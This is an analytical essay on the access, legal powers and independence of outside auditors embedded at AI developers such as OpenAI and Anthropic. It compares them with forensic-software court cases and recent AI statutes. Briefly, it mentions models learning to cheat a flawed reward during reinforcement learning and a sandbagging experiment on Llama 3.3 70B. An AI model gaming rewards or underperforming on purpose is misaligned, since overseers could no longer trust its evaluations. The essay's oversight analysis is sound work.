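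Reinforcement learning, the subject of METR's work at OpenAI, is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and an automatic system rewards the better attempts. A flaw in that system can teach the model to cheat. An evaluator who sees several checkpoints from the run can tell roughly when the cheating began.

Logs are therefore part of most of these agreements, and training data are part of some. It is less clear whether the agreements include weights. OpenAI offers "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs. A checkpoint consists of weights, but an evaluator can run one on the company's computers without holding a copy. Goodfire's work requires access to at least the activations. For most purposes, being able to run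 and alter the model matters more than having a copy of the weights. In the sandbagging experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the auditors' most useful technique was training the model on a correct demonstration.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these contracts. The nonprofit's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They may use some of their own tests and software. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand, can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computers and pays to run the models.

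If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The committee's role is the closest in the contract to a judge's, but the committee is part of the organisation being examined. Transluce can also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This may be the only sanction available to an auditor. Pickett's lawyers would have had little use for it because they could ask a court to order disclosure.

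Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers the most important to examine early. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the Alcotest case, the court learned of the fuel-cell adjustment only from a remark by the programmer. Under its terms, Apollo could investigate a similar remark from an OpenAI employee, but if OpenAI declined to confirm it and no record showed it, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined.

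Under the agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain such limits publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the project. The project involves six staff for four months.

Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed all four evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. Many safety researchers shared that view, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The critics are right about the pledge, but the pilots already offer more technical access than Pickett's expert was offered,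 because the evaluators can run what they inspect.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's first large report from its work inside Anthropic shows both the value and the main drawback of access by agreement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for most of the speed-up.

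In August, Anthropic had publicly estimated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of the document containing that estimate. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. One of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

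The difference matters because the company had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Nobody could have reached that judgment by querying the models from outside, because it depended on how the company worked and what it wrote privately.

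However, readers of METR's report have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories it had described in October, though this assessment may have had its own agreement. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

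A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

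A US court would probably have let the other side's expert read the confidential evidence under a protective order and then question METR's researchers about it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader might have drawn a different conclusion. Anthropic could get some of the benefit of cross-examination, without publishing the evidence, by showing it to another evaluator and letting that evaluator publish its own verdict.

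### What the statutes require

Contracts like these depend on the developer's consent. Four laws now regulate large AI developers in ways that affect auditors' access. The European Union's law is the closest to a court order.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when that information is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may request access to the model for these evaluations "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another.

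The wording doesn't mention weights, activations or logs. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include fine-tuning a model or reading its activations, and a demand for information under Article 91 could cover logs. A developer might dispute either reading. The Commission must give reasons for its request and set a deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

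These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. An independent auditor cannot use them directly, but the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Such an expert would be in much the same position as Nathaniel Adams in *Johnson*, working for someone with the legal power to get access to the program. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions.

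California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When the developer releases a new model, it must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to give evaluators any particular access, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a shallow outside test.

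SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text could help a later investigation, and the state's Attorney General might seek it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, so an auditor cannot use the law to compel anything.

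New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Auditors may learn from an incident report where to look, but the act does not entitle them to examine the model.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This gives auditors some leverage even without a power to compel disclosure. If a developer withholds something important, its auditor may not complete the audit, or may complete it only with reservations. Financial auditors have the same leverage over a company that hides its accounts.

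How much access auditors need will depend on what they have to confirm. An auditor might need only documents and interviews to check whether a developer followed its published framework. But to check a claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, the auditor would have to test the model, and probably fine-tune it in case it had the ability but did not show it in ordinary tests. If the audits rely only on documents and interviews, Illinois will have made outside inspection compulsory without giving auditors access to any model's internals.

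### Theft, misuse, privacy and competition

Developers give four main reasons for limiting access. A thief could steal the weights, criminals could use a model without its safeguards, users could lose their privacy, and rivals could learn how the company trains its models. Cybergenetics worried mainly about rivals.

Weights are valuable, but they are also much harder to smuggle out than source code. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, which makes two terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the auditor's computer to one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take

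2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

of continuous transfer, during which the company could notice and stop it. TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code, at about 40 characters each, would be gone in seven seconds. A speed limit would not protect against someone with physical access to the storage, but auditors don't need that.

Training methods are different because a useful trick may fit in a sentence, which an auditor can remember. Anthropic removed this information from METR's report. Protecting it is reasonable, both for commercial reasons and because a faster race between developers could be dangerous. But this is mainly an objection to publication, like the one the judges raised in Foley, and METR had already seen the evidence.

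METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality METR uses to prevent leaks. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make it safer to trust METR with secrets, but they also limit whom its researchers can ask for help.

The risk of misuse is greatest when auditors work with versions of a model that lack the usual safeguards. Auditors need those versions because safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own systems and recording what auditors do with it.

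Privacy is the strongest objection to handing over logs of customers' conversations, as the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations showed. This objection is much weaker for logs of training and internal testing, which contain few or no customer conversations. METR's work on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning run uses logs of this kind. For customer logs, an auditor could write a search, have it run on the company's computers, and read only the conversations it flagged, with names removed. The auditor would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged conversations to see what the search had missed.

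### Safeguards measured against Pickett's terms

The judges in Pickett objected that an expert could not run the code, had to copy it by hand and would owe $1 million for even a careless breach. Adams also complained that he couldn't email specialists in other fields during the inspection. Developers and researchers have proposed three kinds of safeguard for AI models, and each fixes some of these problems.

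The simplest arrangement is a room at the developer's office with the developer's equipment. Transluce's pilot works like this, but Transluce's staff can do more than read, since they can run the models and bring some of their own tests. A team also has less need to email outsiders than Adams did, because its members can have different skills. OpenAI's approval of staff is closer to the terms in Pickett, which would have excluded many of the best-qualified experts. Screening for conflicts of interest could have the same effect in AI safety, where many researchers have worked for a developer.

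An auditor who works on the developer's machines can also lose results, as the newspapers suing OpenAI did when their searches were erased, so the auditor needs an encrypted backup elsewhere.

A controlled computing environment can give both sides more protection. In one design, it works as follows:

1. The developer loads the weights into a sealed part of a computer, where the chip encrypts everything in memory.
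2. The auditor loads its own test program into the same sealed part.
3. The chip issues a signed statement of exactly which files it has loaded, and both sides check it.
4. The test runs, and only results of an agreed type and size leave the machine.

The design hides the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Hiding the tests is important for AI because a developer that knows the questions could train the model on them. The design would meet the judges' chief objection in Pickett, since the auditor can run the model. Its weakness is that if only a score may leave the machine, an auditor who gets an odd score can't find out why. Adams needed to follow a sample through the calculation, and an auditor of a model needs something similar, such as the ability to read activations inside the sealed environment and then run another test.

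Cryptographic checks address only whether the auditor has been given the right model. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same one. If the developer publishes the number before the audit, the auditor can confirm that the tested model matches it. The computers that serve customers can also report the number for the model they are running.

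This would have helped in Caneiro, where Adams couldn't confirm that he was reading the code Bode had used. He could have confirmed it with a published hash of Bode's program and the files needed to rebuild the program exactly, though these wouldn't have shown whether the program worked well.

Hashes can also protect logs. A developer could publish a hash of each day's transcripts, and an auditor could later ask for some of them at random and check that they are unchanged. If 1 percent of the transcripts were missing or altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

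1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

But if a developer hid only four transcripts among 481 million, the number Anthropic searched after its cybersecurity incidents, such a sample would have only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including one of them. Random checks can expose large-scale tampering, but an auditor looking for rare incidents must search every transcript.

A more ambitious technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove that a hidden model produced a certain result without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof for a large model takes a great deal of computation, and the auditor must first put each question in exact form. Nobody had known to ask about FST's extra function, and Adams found it because he could look around in the code.

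None of these techniques fixes the penalty clause, which has to be changed in the contract. A fixed penalty for careless mistakes would deter small nonprofits more than large consulting firms, so it could also affect who audits AI.

### Standards and independence

Access terms vary from contract to contract. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. AEF-1, a more general standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive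 the auditor.

A scale like that would help readers compare audits. At present, a six-week review of selected tests and an open-ended study of a whole company may both be called an "independent assessment". According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

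Standards for access do not settle whether an auditor is independent. Gyges (2026) criticized Anthropic's plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

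METR can answer part of Gyges's criticism. It is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones. In November it also published its doubts about the early-warning threshold and disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, neither of which Anthropic had reason to welcome. Gyges was writing before that, and before Anthropic gave up any right to veto reports.

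The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. Six people sharing 481 million transcripts and reading one a minute would each need about 670 years of full-time work. They must rely on AI to read them, and METR gets significant free use of AI models from the companies it assesses. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works on the company's laptops with the company's tools depends on it operationally to some degree, even if its reports are honest.

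Gyges is also right about authority, since Anthropic took on its commitment voluntarily and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access after six weeks. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep that pledge.

Evaluators' financial interests create a similar problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the products it evaluates. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the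 four assessors. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to the report that Mowshowitz cites, but an evaluator that hopes for a better offer has a reason to soften its criticism. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's project looked more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside assessment.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will speak to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, warned the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and work closely with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three acknowledged that other versions of the events were circulating, and their letter alone can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if employees believe they may lose their jobs for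 talking to an evaluator, few will do so, even if a contract permits it. Witnesses in court have more protection, because a subpoena obliges them to answer.

Public funding could make auditors less dependent on AI developers, and a statute could stop developers from dismissing them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.
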